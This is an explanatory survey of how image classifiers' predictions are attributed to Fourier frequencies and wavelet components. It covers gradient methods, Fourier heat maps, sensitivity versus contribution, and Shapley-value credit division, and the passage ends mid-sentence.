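# Feature attribution in frequency and wavelet domains for image classifiers

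## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to frequencies?

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's prediction by giving each input feature a number for its share in that prediction. For image classifiers, the features are usually pixels, and the numbers form a map of the important parts of the image. Some methods instead assign importance to the components of a transformed image. The Fourier transform rewrites the image as a sum of waves, sorted by how fast brightness alternates, while the wavelet transform rewrites it as a sum of small details, sorted by size, orientation and position.

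Interest in these methods comes from the fact that a pixel map cannot easily separate features that occupy the same pixels. If a classifier labels a photograph "zebra" and the map marks the animal's flank, the classifier may have used the outline of the flank, the stripes on it, or grain too fine for a person to notice. The field is still small. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) calls work on explanations outside the model's own input domain "a smaller body of work". Part of the theory comes from research on sound and medical signals.

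### Classifiers and pixel heatmaps

An image classifier is a function that takes an array of pixel values and returns a score for each class in a fixed list. A final step usually converts the scores to probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. The function is typically a deep neural network, whose weights are learned from labelled photographs. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) set out to explain a network that had learned 1,000 classes from 1.2 million images. Someone can inspect every weight of such a network and still not know why it classified a particular picture as a boat.

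A pixel heatmap, or saliency map, colours each pixel by its estimated importance to the output. Simonyan and colleagues computed theirs from the gradient. They started with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the size of a pixel's weight measures how much the pixel matters. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but near any given image its score is approximately a weighted sum plus a constant. The weights in that approximation are the partial derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels, which can all be computed in one backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values of these derivatives, kept the largest across the colour channels at each pixel and drew the result as an image. Bright spots mark pixels where a slight change would move the score a lot.

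Gradients can miss a feature that plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable case: a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from then on. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns the input no importance, although the output would drop to 0 if the input did. Their remedy, integrated gradients, takes in the whole way from absence to presence. One picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for "nothing there" (a black image, say), moves in a straight line from x′ to the actual image x, and averages the gradient along the way:

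attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ between x′ and x)

In the one-variable case, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the full rise in the output. In general, integrated gradients add up to the model's output at the image minus its output at the baseline. This property is called completeness.

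Gradient times input takes less computation than integrated gradients because it skips the averaging and multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient at the image itself. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that, on a linear model, gradient times input, integrated gradients from a zero baseline, and setting one feature at a time to zero all give the same attributions.

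### The same classifier with other features

The same arithmetic works for features other than pixels. Let z be another list of numbers from which the image can be rebuilt exactly, so that x = T⁻¹(z) for some transform T. Then f(T⁻¹(z)) is the same classifier with the same output, and it has a gradient with respect to every entry of z. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) describes this as adding a layer. The transform and its inverse are placed in front of the trained network, and the attribution is read between them. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the network needs no retraining. The paper's attribution method passes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer, and its total over frequencies equals its total over the original time samples.

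Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, adapted integrated gradients in the same way and extended the formula to complex numbers, because Fourier coefficients are complex. They also built a test with a known answer. The inputs are pure oscillations, around 1 Hz for one class and around 4 Hz for the other. The network, which they designed by hand, has one filter that passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and another that passes frequencies above it. Integrated gradients over time points highlight moments at regular intervals, which reveal little about what the network is doing. Integrated gradients over frequencies highlight the 1 Hz component for one class and the 4 Hz component for the other. The test favours the frequency map because the network was built to separate frequencies, but it shows that two correct maps of the same computation can differ greatly in how much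 a reader can learn from them.

Attribution can also use patterns other than Fourier waves and wavelets. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) write the input as a weighted sum of patterns from any dictionary, plus a remainder. They can then score a pattern by subtracting it from the input and recording the drop in the output. They object that Fourier and wavelet transforms fix the number and shape of the patterns in advance, so a user cannot add one that the application calls for.

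### The Fourier transform: frequency without location

The two-dimensional Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves, each of them a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes that covers the whole frame. For an image of N by N pixels, the coefficient of the wave with u cycles across the width and v cycles down the height is

F(u, v) = (1/N) Σ x(m, n) · e^(−2πi(um + vn)/N)

where the sum runs over all pixel positions (m, n). The balance between u and v sets the tilt of the stripes. Their distance from (0, 0) sets the spatial frequency, which is how fast brightness alternates across the image. F(0, 0) is proportional to the average brightness. The low frequencies around it carry broad shading, and the high ones carry fine detail. Researchers often lump a range of frequencies together as one feature, a frequency band.

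Each coefficient is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the wave, and its phase gives the position of the crests. In an image with real pixel values, F(u, v) and F(−u, −v) have equal magnitude and together describe one wave, so charts of Fourier importance tend to be symmetric about their centre.

Every pixel contributes to every Fourier coefficient, so a frequency has no particular location in the image. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Wavelets* (Hege, Kolek and Kutyniok, 2022) describes the Fourier transform as having full frequency resolution and no spatial resolution. If a patch of fine ripple moves from the top left of a blank image to the bottom right, only the phases of the coefficients change, and their magnitudes stay the same. The phases still encode the patch's position, since the inverse transform restores the image exactly, but this information is spread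 across many coefficients, and nobody can read it there.

### The wavelet transform: scale, orientation and location

The discrete wavelet transform trades some precision about frequency for information about location. Its building blocks are copies of one short waveform, the mother wavelet, stretched and shifted by different amounts. The simplest mother wavelet is the Haar wavelet, which is +1 on one interval and −1 on the next, so it measures the difference between neighbours. Daubechies wavelets are smoother.

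The wavelet transform splits an image repeatedly. With the Haar wavelet, one filter averages neighbouring pixels and another takes their difference, first along the rows and then along the columns, and the transform keeps every second result. This produces four arrays, each half the width and half the height of the image. One is a blurred copy of the image, and its entries are the approximation coefficients. The other three contain the coefficients for horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. The next level applies the same step to the blurred copy.

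Picture a greyscale photograph, 256 by 256 pixels, of a striped awning under a clear sky, and split it three times. The usual display packs all the arrays into a square the size of the original, as Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, do for five scales:

- The outermost L-shape consists of three arrays of 128 by 128, with the finest detail: the weave of the cloth, camera noise, the sharp part of each stripe's edge.
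- Inside it lies a smaller L of three 64 by 64 arrays, where the weave has gone and the edges remain.
- The third L, of three 32 by 32 arrays, holds the broad contrasts between one stripe and the next and the outline of the awning. A Haar coefficient here covers a block of 8 by 8 pixels.
- In the last corner sits a 32 by 32 thumbnail of the whole scene, the approximation.

All three L-shapes are nearly empty where the sky was. The arrays hold 49,152, 12,288, 3,072 and 1,024 numbers, for a total of 65,536, which is the number of pixels, and the inverse transform rebuilds the photograph from them without loss. A coefficient's scale is the size of the detail it describes. Finer scales correspond to higher frequencies, but each scale spans an octave, so two ripples with slightly different frequencies fall into the same arrays.

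### Four pixels, four explanations

A very small example brings out what the choice of features does. Take an "image" of four pixels in a row, x = (6, 4, 6, 4), and a model that computes

f(x) = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ = 6 − 4 + 6 − 4 = 4

The model responds to fine light-dark alternation and to nothing else.

The model's gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1) for any input. Taking absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues did, gives a flat heatmap of (1, 1, 1, 1). This map correctly shows that each pixel has the same amount of influence on the output. But it leaves out that brightening one pixel raises the output while brightening its neighbour lowers it, and this alternating pattern is the only one the model responds to.

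Gradient times input restores the signs and gives (6, −4, 6, −4), which sums to the output of 4. Raising every pixel by 100 leaves the output at 4 but changes the attributions to (106, −104, 106, −104), which mostly reflect overall brightness that cancels out in the sum. Large attributions therefore do not necessarily mean that the bright pixels count strongly for the class and the dark ones against it. The attributions also depend on the baseline. With a uniform grey of 5 as the baseline instead of black, integrated gradients are (1, 1, 1, 1), so the map is flat again.

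For the Fourier view, split the signal into its waves:

(6, 4, 6, 4) = 5 × (1, 1, 1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1, 1, −1)

The signal contains no wave with one cycle over the four pixels. The model returns 0 for the constant part and 4 for the alternating part, so the highest frequency gets all 4 and the mean gets 0. Raising the brightness by 100 changes neither number. This result describes the model very well, but it contains no positions. The signal (7, 3, 5, 5) also produces an output of 4, and the highest frequency again gets all of it, even though the alternation that produces the output is now only in the first two pixels.

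The Haar transform of (6, 4, 6, 4) has an approximation coefficient of (6 + 4 + 6 + 4)/2 = 10, a coarse detail coefficient of (6 + 4 − 6 − 4)/2 = 0, and two fine detail coefficients of (6 − 4)/√2 = √2, one for each pair of pixels. The model's gradient with respect to either fine coefficient is also √2, so each has an attribution of √2 × √2 = 2. The approximation and coarse detail coefficients have an attribution of 0.

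| Features | Attribution for (6, 4, 6, 4) | Attribution for (7, 3, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, absolute gradient | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Pixels, gradient times input | 6, −4, 6, −4 | 7, −3, 5, −5 |
| Fourier: mean, one cycle, two cycles | 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 4 |
| Haar: approximation, coarse detail, two fine details | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 4, 0 |

Only the Haar row shows both how fine the pattern is and where it is. However, a reader can't tell from the two 2s that the details form one regular pattern across the signal, which is obvious from the Fourier row. Haar also pairs the pixels in a fixed way, the first with the second and the third with the fourth. If a model computed x₃ − x₂, the Haar attribution would divide its output of 2 equally between the two fine coefficients, although neither is the contrast the model uses.

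The example also favors the transforms, because its model is itself a Fourier wave. For a model that returns only the first pixel, f(x) = x₁ = 6, the pixel attribution is (6, 0, 0, 0), while the Fourier attribution assigns 5 to the mean and 1 to the highest frequency. Which features give the shorter and clearer account depends on what the model computes, and nobody knows that beforehand for a trained network.

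### Sensitivity, contribution and sufficiency

"Important" can mean that the output would change if the feature changed, that the feature makes up part of the output, or that the feature is enough to keep the output as it is. A feature can be important in one sense but not in another, and the methods in this field do not all use the same definition.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a model that predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. If someone invests $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the prediction is far more sensitive to the second, where each extra dollar adds $10. Yet the first contributes $105,000 to the total and the second only $10,000. For images, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, describe sensitivity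 as what makes a picture more or less a car, and contribution as what makes it a car. The same difference appears in the four-pixel model when the input is the constant signal (5, 5, 5, 5). The output is 0, so no frequency contributes anything, but the model is exactly as sensitive to the highest frequency as before.

Mask explanations are based on sufficiency. Kolek and colleagues look for a mask that keeps relatively few components of the image, replaces the rest with random values, and roughly preserves the model's output. The result depends strongly on the choice of features. In the four-pixel example, if removed components are set to zero, the highest Fourier frequency alone preserves the output of 4. Preserving it takes two coefficients in the Haar basis and all four pixels in the pixel basis, because the first pixel alone gives 6, the first and third give 12, and the first two give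 2.

Sufficiency and contribution differ when a model has redundant cues. For example, a classifier might answer "cat" if it finds either whiskers or pointed ears, and a photograph might contain both. Each cue is sufficient, so removing only one doesn't change the answer, and a method that divides credit between them would probably give each about half. A mask that shows only the whiskers would correctly identify a sufficient cue, but it would mislead readers about what the classifier uses because it leaves out the ears.

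Fourier sensitivity maps perturb an image one frequency at a time and measure the classifier's sensitivity to each. Methods that divide credit among frequency bands measure contribution, and wavelet and shearlet masks test sufficiency. The Wavelet Attribution Method, presented in *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025), measures sensitivity in the version built on plain gradients and contribution in the version built on integrated gradients.

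### One image or the whole model

Any of these questions can concern a single prediction or the model's behaviour in general. Simonyan and colleagues already offered a tool for each level. Their heatmap explains the prediction for one image, and their optimisation method generates a synthetic image that the network scores highly for a class, without reference to any particular input. Writers often call these levels local and global, but Ancona and colleagues use the same words for sensitivity and contribution, which can cause confusion.

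Frequencies are better suited than pixels to describing a whole model. The pixel in row 40, column 60 may be part of an ear in one photograph and part of the sky in the next, so an average of a thousand pixel heatmaps is mostly a blur. But a wave of 30 cycles per image width is the same feature in every photograph, as is a wavelet scale, so it is natural to average explanations of single images over a dataset and present the result as a profile of the model.

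Averaging attributions over images can still hide a frequency's effect. The four-pixel model outputs 4 for (6, 4, 6, 4) and −4 for (4, 6, 4, 6), and the highest frequency accounts for both outputs entirely. That frequency's signed attributions average to zero, even though the model depends on nothing else. Averaging absolute values avoids the cancellation but discards the direction of the effect. It also cannot distinguish a model that uses two bands a little in every image from one that uses one band heavily in half the images and the other band heavily in the rest.

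## How is sensitivity to each Fourier frequency measured?

The most common test adds a wave of one frequency to a set of photographs and counts the classifier's mistakes. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues gave this test its standard form in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) and called the resulting chart a Fourier heat map. They wanted to know why training methods that protect a network against some kinds of image damage, such as random noise, often make it more vulnerable to others, such as fog.

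### The Fourier heat map

The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a frequency (i, j) and build a pattern U of parallel stripes with that frequency. Its Fourier transform is zero except at (i, j) and the mirror position, and its squared pixel values sum to 1.
2. Add the pattern to each test image X, which gives X + r·v·U. The number v sets the strength of the wave. The sign r is +1 or −1 at random, so about half the images get the stripes with light and dark swapped. Each colour channel gets its own perturbation.
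3. Run the classifier on the altered images and record its error rate.
4. Colour the point (i, j) by that error rate and go on to the next frequency. Low frequencies sit at the centre of the chart.

Every pattern has the same norm (the square root of the summed squares), so the waves differ only in frequency and tilt. In the four-pixel model, which computes x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄, the highest-frequency pattern is U = (½, −½, ½, −½). With v = 2, adding vU to the signal (6, 4, 6, 4) gives (7, 3, 7, 3) and raises the output from 4 to 8, while subtracting it gives (5, 5, 5, 5) and lowers the output to 0. No other wave changes the output.

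A change to an image affects a classifier's error rate only if it is large enough to alter the predicted class, so the chart depends on v. Yin and colleagues used a norm of 4 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and 15.7 for ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels. The typical change per pixel is about 32 brightness levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10 and 18 for ImageNet. The stripes are visible, but a person can still recognise the object. When they raised the norm to 40 on ImageNet, the error rate was at least 95% over a large area around the centre, and the chart lost most of its detail there.

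The CIFAR-10 experiment compared three versions of one convolutional network: one with ordinary training; one trained on images with added Gaussian noise, which is random and independent at every pixel; and one with adversarial training, which uses images that an algorithm has altered to fool the network. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were far more robust at high frequencies but slightly worse at the very lowest. This weakness was clearer in a separate test with noise of norm 8 confined to the 3 by 3 block of lowest frequencies, where the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of either of the others.

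The ImageNet comparison did not include an adversarially trained network. Training with noise produced the same trade-off on ImageNet. AutoAugment, which applies a varied mix of image transformations during training, gave the largest area of low error around the centre.

These charts help explain why training that improves accuracy on one kind of damaged image can reduce it on another. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change low frequencies, while random noise has much more high-frequency content than a photograph. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell from 90% with ordinary training to 72% with noise training and 73% with adversarial training. On images with shot noise, the grain typical of poor light, accuracy rose from 68% with ordinary training to 92% with noise training and 83% with adversarial training.

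Yin and colleagues found a limit to the explanation. They trained a network on random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as fog. The network's heat map improved at low frequencies, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog dropped from 74% to 46%. Real fog is a structured combination of many waves, and testing one wave at a time can't show how a network responds to the combination.

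### Why waves and not pixels?

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) had already drawn similar charts in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, and they had a mathematical reason to expect waves to be harmful. A convolutional layer slides the same small filters over every position in the image. If the image wraps around at its edges, sliding a filter over a wave returns the same wave, possibly shifted and with a different strength. A stack of such layers with no nonlinearity between them therefore multiplies each frequency by its own factor, without mixing frequencies. The input pattern it amplifies most is a single wave, with some weighting of the colour channels.

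Tsuzuku and Sato proved this and extended the proof to normalisation layers and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Layers that shrink the image mix a few frequencies together, so the pattern they amplify most is a combination of those frequencies. Real networks also have nonlinear steps between layers, so the theorem gives a reason to run the test but doesn't guarantee its result.

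Each wave is scored by its fool ratio, the percentage of images whose predicted class changes when the wave is added. On CIFAR-10, with no pixel changing by more than 10 levels out of 255, the worst wave for a Wide ResNet had a fool ratio of 82.3%, compared with 8.1% for random noise with the same limit. On ImageNet, one fixed wave with a limit of 20 levels changed between 62% and 76% of predictions across four architectures, while random noise changed 15% to 20%.

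Then they ran the same test with single pixels, raising one pixel by the full brightness range and clipping the result. The fool ratio was almost 0% in every setting. The comparison is reasonably fair for CIFAR, because a wave with a peak of 10 levels has a norm of about 0.9 in each colour channel, and a single pixel value can change by at most 1. It is much less fair for ImageNet, where the wave has a norm of about 12 per channel, so the pixel test was far weaker.

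A fully connected network, which has no sliding filters, mostly lacked such weak spots. This suggests that the sensitivity comes from the convolutional architecture as well as the images.

The two papers seem to disagree about ImageNet. Tsuzuku and Sato found networks most sensitive to middle frequencies and relatively robust to high ones, while Yin and colleagues described an ordinary network as sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. But the main ImageNet chart from Yin and colleagues covers only the central 63 by 63 frequencies. It stops at 31 cycles per image width, which is in the lower part of the spectrum, since a 224-pixel image can contain frequencies up to 112. Tsuzuku and Sato also use a different layout, with high frequencies at the centre.

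### Sensitivity from the gradient

A heat map of the central square of 63 by 63 frequencies takes about 99 million runs of the network, because each of its 1,985 distinct waves is tested on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, replaced the added waves with a gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass per image. They proved that the gradient with respect to the Fourier coefficients is the Fourier transform of the pixel gradient if the transform preserves lengths. The same holds for length-preserving wavelet transforms.

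Their method computes the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training minimises, with respect to every pixel. It averages the three colour channels and takes the Fourier transform G(u, v) of the result. It then adds up the squared magnitudes in each ring at distance k from the centre and divides by the total:

P_k = Σ |G(u, v)|² over ring k ÷ Σ |G(u, v)|² over all frequencies except (0, 0)

The list of all the P_k, averaged over images, is the model's Fourier sensitivity. In their experiments, the average covers 1,000 validation images.

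Besides differing in speed, the gradient measures the effect of a very small change, while a heat map measures the effect of a visible one. The loss can also rise without any prediction changing. Because the P_k are shares that add up to 1, two networks have identical profiles even if one's gradient is a hundred times smaller than the other's at every frequency, which makes it much more stable.

A ring of radius 60 contains about twice as many frequencies as a ring of radius 30, so a gradient with equal power at every frequency would produce a profile that climbs steadily until the rings reach the edge of the spectrum. This rise could look like a preference for fine detail.

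Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the sensitivity profile depends on the dataset, the architecture and the training method. Ordinarily trained networks were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and to low frequencies on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. On ImageNet, they were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. Among ImageNet architectures, Inception v3 was more sensitive to low frequencies, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, was more sensitive to middle and high ones. Adversarial training moved the peak to low frequencies on every dataset. Error-rate heat maps for CIFAR-10 and SVHN agreed with the gradient profiles, which is good evidence that the two methods measure related things.

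The two methods agree less well on noise training, which greatly changed the heat maps of Yin and colleagues but shifted the gradient profile only slightly. This may be because the profile gives only each frequency's share of the total sensitivity, so it can't show a drop across all frequencies.

Some theory supports the dependence on the dataset. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) defines sensitivity differently, as the strength of a network's response to an image of a single wave. For a simple convolutional network trained without labels, its theory predicts the general shape of the sensitivity chart from the average strength of each frequency in the training images.

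### Sensitivity is not contribution

As in the example of the two investments, a frequency with high sensitivity can make a small contribution. Write an image as a sum of waves of norm 1, with zₖ as the amount of wave k. A linear model's output is then

f = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

The sensitivity to wave k is the weight wₖ, whatever the image contains. The wave's contribution is wₖzₖ, the weight times the amount of that wave in the image.

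Suppose a low-frequency wave has a weight of 1 and a high-frequency wave has a weight of 5, and a photograph contains 100 units of the first and 2 of the second.

| | Weight (sensitivity) | Amount in the image | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency wave | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| High-frequency wave | 5 | 2 | 10 |

Natural images resemble this example because most of their energy is in low frequencies. Krishnamachari and colleagues point out that photographs without their low frequencies usually look empty until someone boosts the contrast. A heat map is made by adding the same amount of every frequency, which at the high end can be far more than any ordinary photograph contains. Ordinary training also does little to shrink a network's weight on a component that is nearly always close to zero. A network can therefore make large errors when high frequencies are added, even if it gets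 most of its evidence from low ones.

An experiment that Krishnamachari and colleagues ran for a different purpose shows the gap in a real network. They trained a ResNet-50 on 25 ImageNet classes with a penalty on gradient power in the low and middle frequencies, up to a radius of about 75, which made the network most sensitive to high frequencies. They then removed everything beyond a radius of 37 from the test images, so that only frequencies from the penalised range remained. Accuracy fell from 87.3% to 78.2%, compared with a fall from 84.6% to 77.2% for a network with ordinary training. If the sensitivity profile listed the frequencies the network uses, accuracy would have fallen much further. A deep network isn't linear, and its gradient may be different on blurred images, but the profile clearly did not show which frequencies the network could use to recognise objects.

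Sensitivity to a frequency and its contribution to the prediction sometimes go together. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which is most sensitive to high frequencies, fell from 94.9% to 24.9% accuracy when the images kept only frequencies within a radius of 7. Removing frequencies is closer to a test of contribution than adding waves is, but it can mislead when two bands carry the same information. Methods based on Shapley values, a rule for sharing credit, try to handle this problem.

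### Measurements on current models

The early charts cover networks from 2018 and 2019, most of them convolutional and trained on labelled photographs. Many newer systems build on large pretrained transformers. Two common ones are CLIP, trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, trained on images without labels.

Researchers still use heat maps, often on a small scale. *FastDINOv2* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained DINOv2 models on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on five images per class. Its training method, which starts with low-resolution images and later adds patches of noise, gave much lower error than standard training at low-to-middle frequencies but higher error in part of the middle-to-high range. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) computes its heat maps on CIFAR-10 and leaves a systematic analysis of larger images to future work. A variant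 that adds random noise from a whole frequency band at once takes less computation, which allowed *The Shape of Events* (2026) to test models on the ImageNet validation set.

In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP by measuring the gradient of the loss with respect to the magnitude of each Fourier coefficient. In every model they tested, roughly 90% of the gradient energy was in the middle and high frequencies. They also built adversarial perturbations (small changes computed to cause errors), each confined to a single frequency band. Low-frequency perturbations needed a limit of 16 out of 255 pixel levels to do as much damage as high-frequency perturbations did with a limit of 2.

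The 90% figure may be less striking than it seems. The band experiment defines low frequencies as 0 to 30. If this is a radius in a 224 by 224 spectrum, it covers only about 6% of all frequencies, so an evenly spread gradient would have about 94% of its energy outside that range. The perturbation test is stronger evidence that CLIP is more sensitive to finer detail.

Nie and colleagues conclude that CLIP gives middle and high frequencies too much weight in its predictions, but another of their experiments qualifies this. When they blurred 1,000 clean ImageNet photographs, CLIP's internal description of each image stayed close to the original even after heavy filtering, while the descriptions of adversarial images changed sharply. CLIP is therefore very sensitive to fine detail that an attacker adds, but the fine detail already in a normal photograph has a fairly small effect on its description.

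Other work infers sensitivity from the frequencies in adversarial perturbations. An attacker limited to a small perturbation concentrates it at the frequencies where the model responds most, so the perturbation's spectrum resembles the gradient profile, as Krishnamachari and colleagues observed. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) used this method and found that a standard ImageNet vision transformer was less sensitive to high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. The ImageNet transformer also responded more strongly to middle frequencies than the other two ImageNet models in the comparison. The paper calls this "reliance", although the method measures sensitivity.

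*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such a profile explains a model's behaviour. It studies networks trained to make their internal activity resemble recordings from the human visual system. The more robust of these networks had more perturbation energy between 28 and 56 cycles per image, a band people rely on to recognise objects. Across models, the rank correlation between energy in this band and the gain in robustness was 0.98.

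They then trained new networks to favour that band directly, by scrambling the phases of all other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. Robustness did not improve and sometimes got worse. A bias towards low frequencies helped only a little, even though it shifted the profile much more than the brain-based training had. So although frequency profile correlated almost perfectly with robustness, the correlation did little to explain what makes a network robust.

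Studies of models that answer questions about images have begun to test added noise and removed frequencies together. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) adjusts both so that the image changes by the same amount whichever band is tested. Otherwise, removing low frequencies would change the image far more than removing high ones. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), removing either end of the spectrum could change a model's answer. The answer's margin over the next-best one shrank gradually well before the answer changed, so no single band decided the result.

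### Frequency information from layer to layer

Heat maps can also show sensitivity at each layer of the network. Yin and colleagues (2019) made such maps by measuring how far each layer's output moved when they added a wave to the image. In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) instead studied how much one can learn about an image's frequencies from a given layer of CLIP or DINOv2, which they call spectral accessibility.

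They took 10,000 images each from ImageNet and COCO, another photograph collection, and converted them to greyscale. They divided the spectrum into 12 bands and calculated the share of each image's energy in each band. For every band and layer, they then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the layer's values that predicts this share. The score is the correlation between predicted and true shares on images that the probe had not seen. The ImageNet averages over all bands are:

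| Model | Patch input | Middle layer | Last layer | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Accessibility peaks in the middle layers of all three networks. CLIP's final step, which compresses the image representation for comparison with text, loses no more accessibility than a random compression to the same size would. DINOv2 loses accessibility in every band at its output, especially at low-to-middle frequencies. This drop is measured between two summaries of the same layer, an average over all patches and a single summary token, so it reflects how DINOv2 pools information rather than further processing.

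The low scores at the input are hard to interpret because a linear probe would do badly there even if no information were missing. The values at this stage are weighted sums of pixels, so a linear probe can only compute more weighted sums of pixels, while energy depends on squares. Part of the rise towards the middle layers therefore comes from the choice of probe.

The probes also predict only how much fine or coarse detail an image has, which a network might infer from recognising a forest or a clear sky. Kitessa and Zhao note that their analysis is observational and doesn't establish causes. A layer can hold information about a band without any later layer using that information, and testing whether the network's prediction depends on it would require changing it inside the network.

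## How can credit be divided among frequency bands?

The simplest way to measure a band's contribution is to remove it from the image and record how far the output drops. This works if every band adds a fixed amount to the output, but deep networks can combine bands. The blurred outline of an animal and the fine pattern of its coat may together identify a species that neither would identify alone.

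Suppose a classifier's score for the correct class is 0 when the image contains no frequency bands, 2 with only the low band, 0.5 with only the high band, and 4 with both. Removing the low band from the full image lowers the score by 3.5, and removing the high band lowers it by 2. These drops add up to 5.5, more than the full score of 4, because 1.5 of the score appears only when both bands are present. Removing either band eliminates that 1.5, so adding the drops counts it twice. Adding the scores for each band alone gives 2.5, which omits the 1.5 entirely.

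Removal also gives too little credit to redundant cues, like the cat's whiskers and pointed ears. If either band alone gives the full score of 4, removing just one leaves the score unchanged.

### The Shapley value

Credit can be divided among frequency bands using Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in game theory in 1953 to share a team's earnings among players who are worth more, or less, together than apart. Bands are added to the image one at a time, and each gets credit for the resulting change in score. A band's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

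Two bands can be added in two orders. If the low band comes first, it adds 2 and the high band then adds another 2. If the high band comes first, it adds 0.5 and the low band then adds 3.5. Averaging over the two orders gives the low band a share of (2 + 3.5)/2 = 2.75 and the high band a share of (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25.

| | Low band | High band | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the band alone | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
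| Loss when the band is removed | 3.5 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Shapley value | 2.75 | 1.25 | 4 |

In the redundant case, each band gets 2.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total; two bands that always add the same amount get equal shares; a band that never changes the score gets nothing; and if two scores are added together, so are the shares. Because of the second condition, the rule splits the joint gain of 1.5 in the result above equally, with 0.75 going to each band. You can't tell from the shares alone that there was a joint gain, because a model that simply added 2.75 for one band and 1.25 for the other would get the same shares.

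*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) lists two common objections to Shapley values: they take a lot of computation, and they can give credit to irrelevant variables. The second objection is weaker when the classifier is fixed and the bands are filtered directly, because a band that never affects the output then gets exactly zero credit. But a band can still earn credit for its effect on filtered images that the classifier would never receive in use.

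### First applications to frequencies

de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data*, computed Shapley values for Fourier frequencies by filling in the missing frequencies from other images. They compared two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. For a photograph of a horse, the ordinary network drew on high frequencies, while the adversarially trained network used only low ones. A small adversarial perturbation changed the ordinary network's answer to "ship", and the Shapley values traced the mistake to high frequencies. Averages over the dataset showed the same difference between the networks.

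For larger ImageNet photographs, they grouped the frequencies into 25 bins and got similar results. They also explained a network that recognises 47 kinds of texture. For images of banded and woven surfaces, its Shapley values peaked clearly at high frequencies, matching the surfaces' regular patterns.

*Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) also concluded that ordinary networks depend more on high frequencies and robust networks on low ones. It blocked out frequencies instead of averaging over combinations of them, so the broad contrast does not depend on how credit is divided.

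### How I-ASIDE works

I-ASIDE applies the Shapley value to a whole model to explain why some networks withstand damaged images better than others. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024), in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, start from the fact that a photograph's energy falls steeply as frequency rises. White noise has the same energy at every frequency, so it drowns out fine detail long before it affects broad shading. They found a similar pattern for several other corruptions and for adversarial attacks, so they call low frequencies robust features and high frequencies non-robust ones.

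The method first divides the spectrum into M bands, numbered from 0 (lowest) to M − 1 (highest). The bands are square rings around the centre of the spectrum, because circular rings would extend past its edges and lose some of their frequencies. With eight rings of equal width, the outermost contains 15 times as many frequencies as the innermost.

Next, the method makes a filtered copy of each image for every combination of bands. It takes the Fourier transform, sets the coefficients outside the chosen bands to zero and transforms back. Eight bands give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, from the empty image to the original photograph.

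The classifier then processes all these copies, and a characteristic function assigns a value to each combination S:
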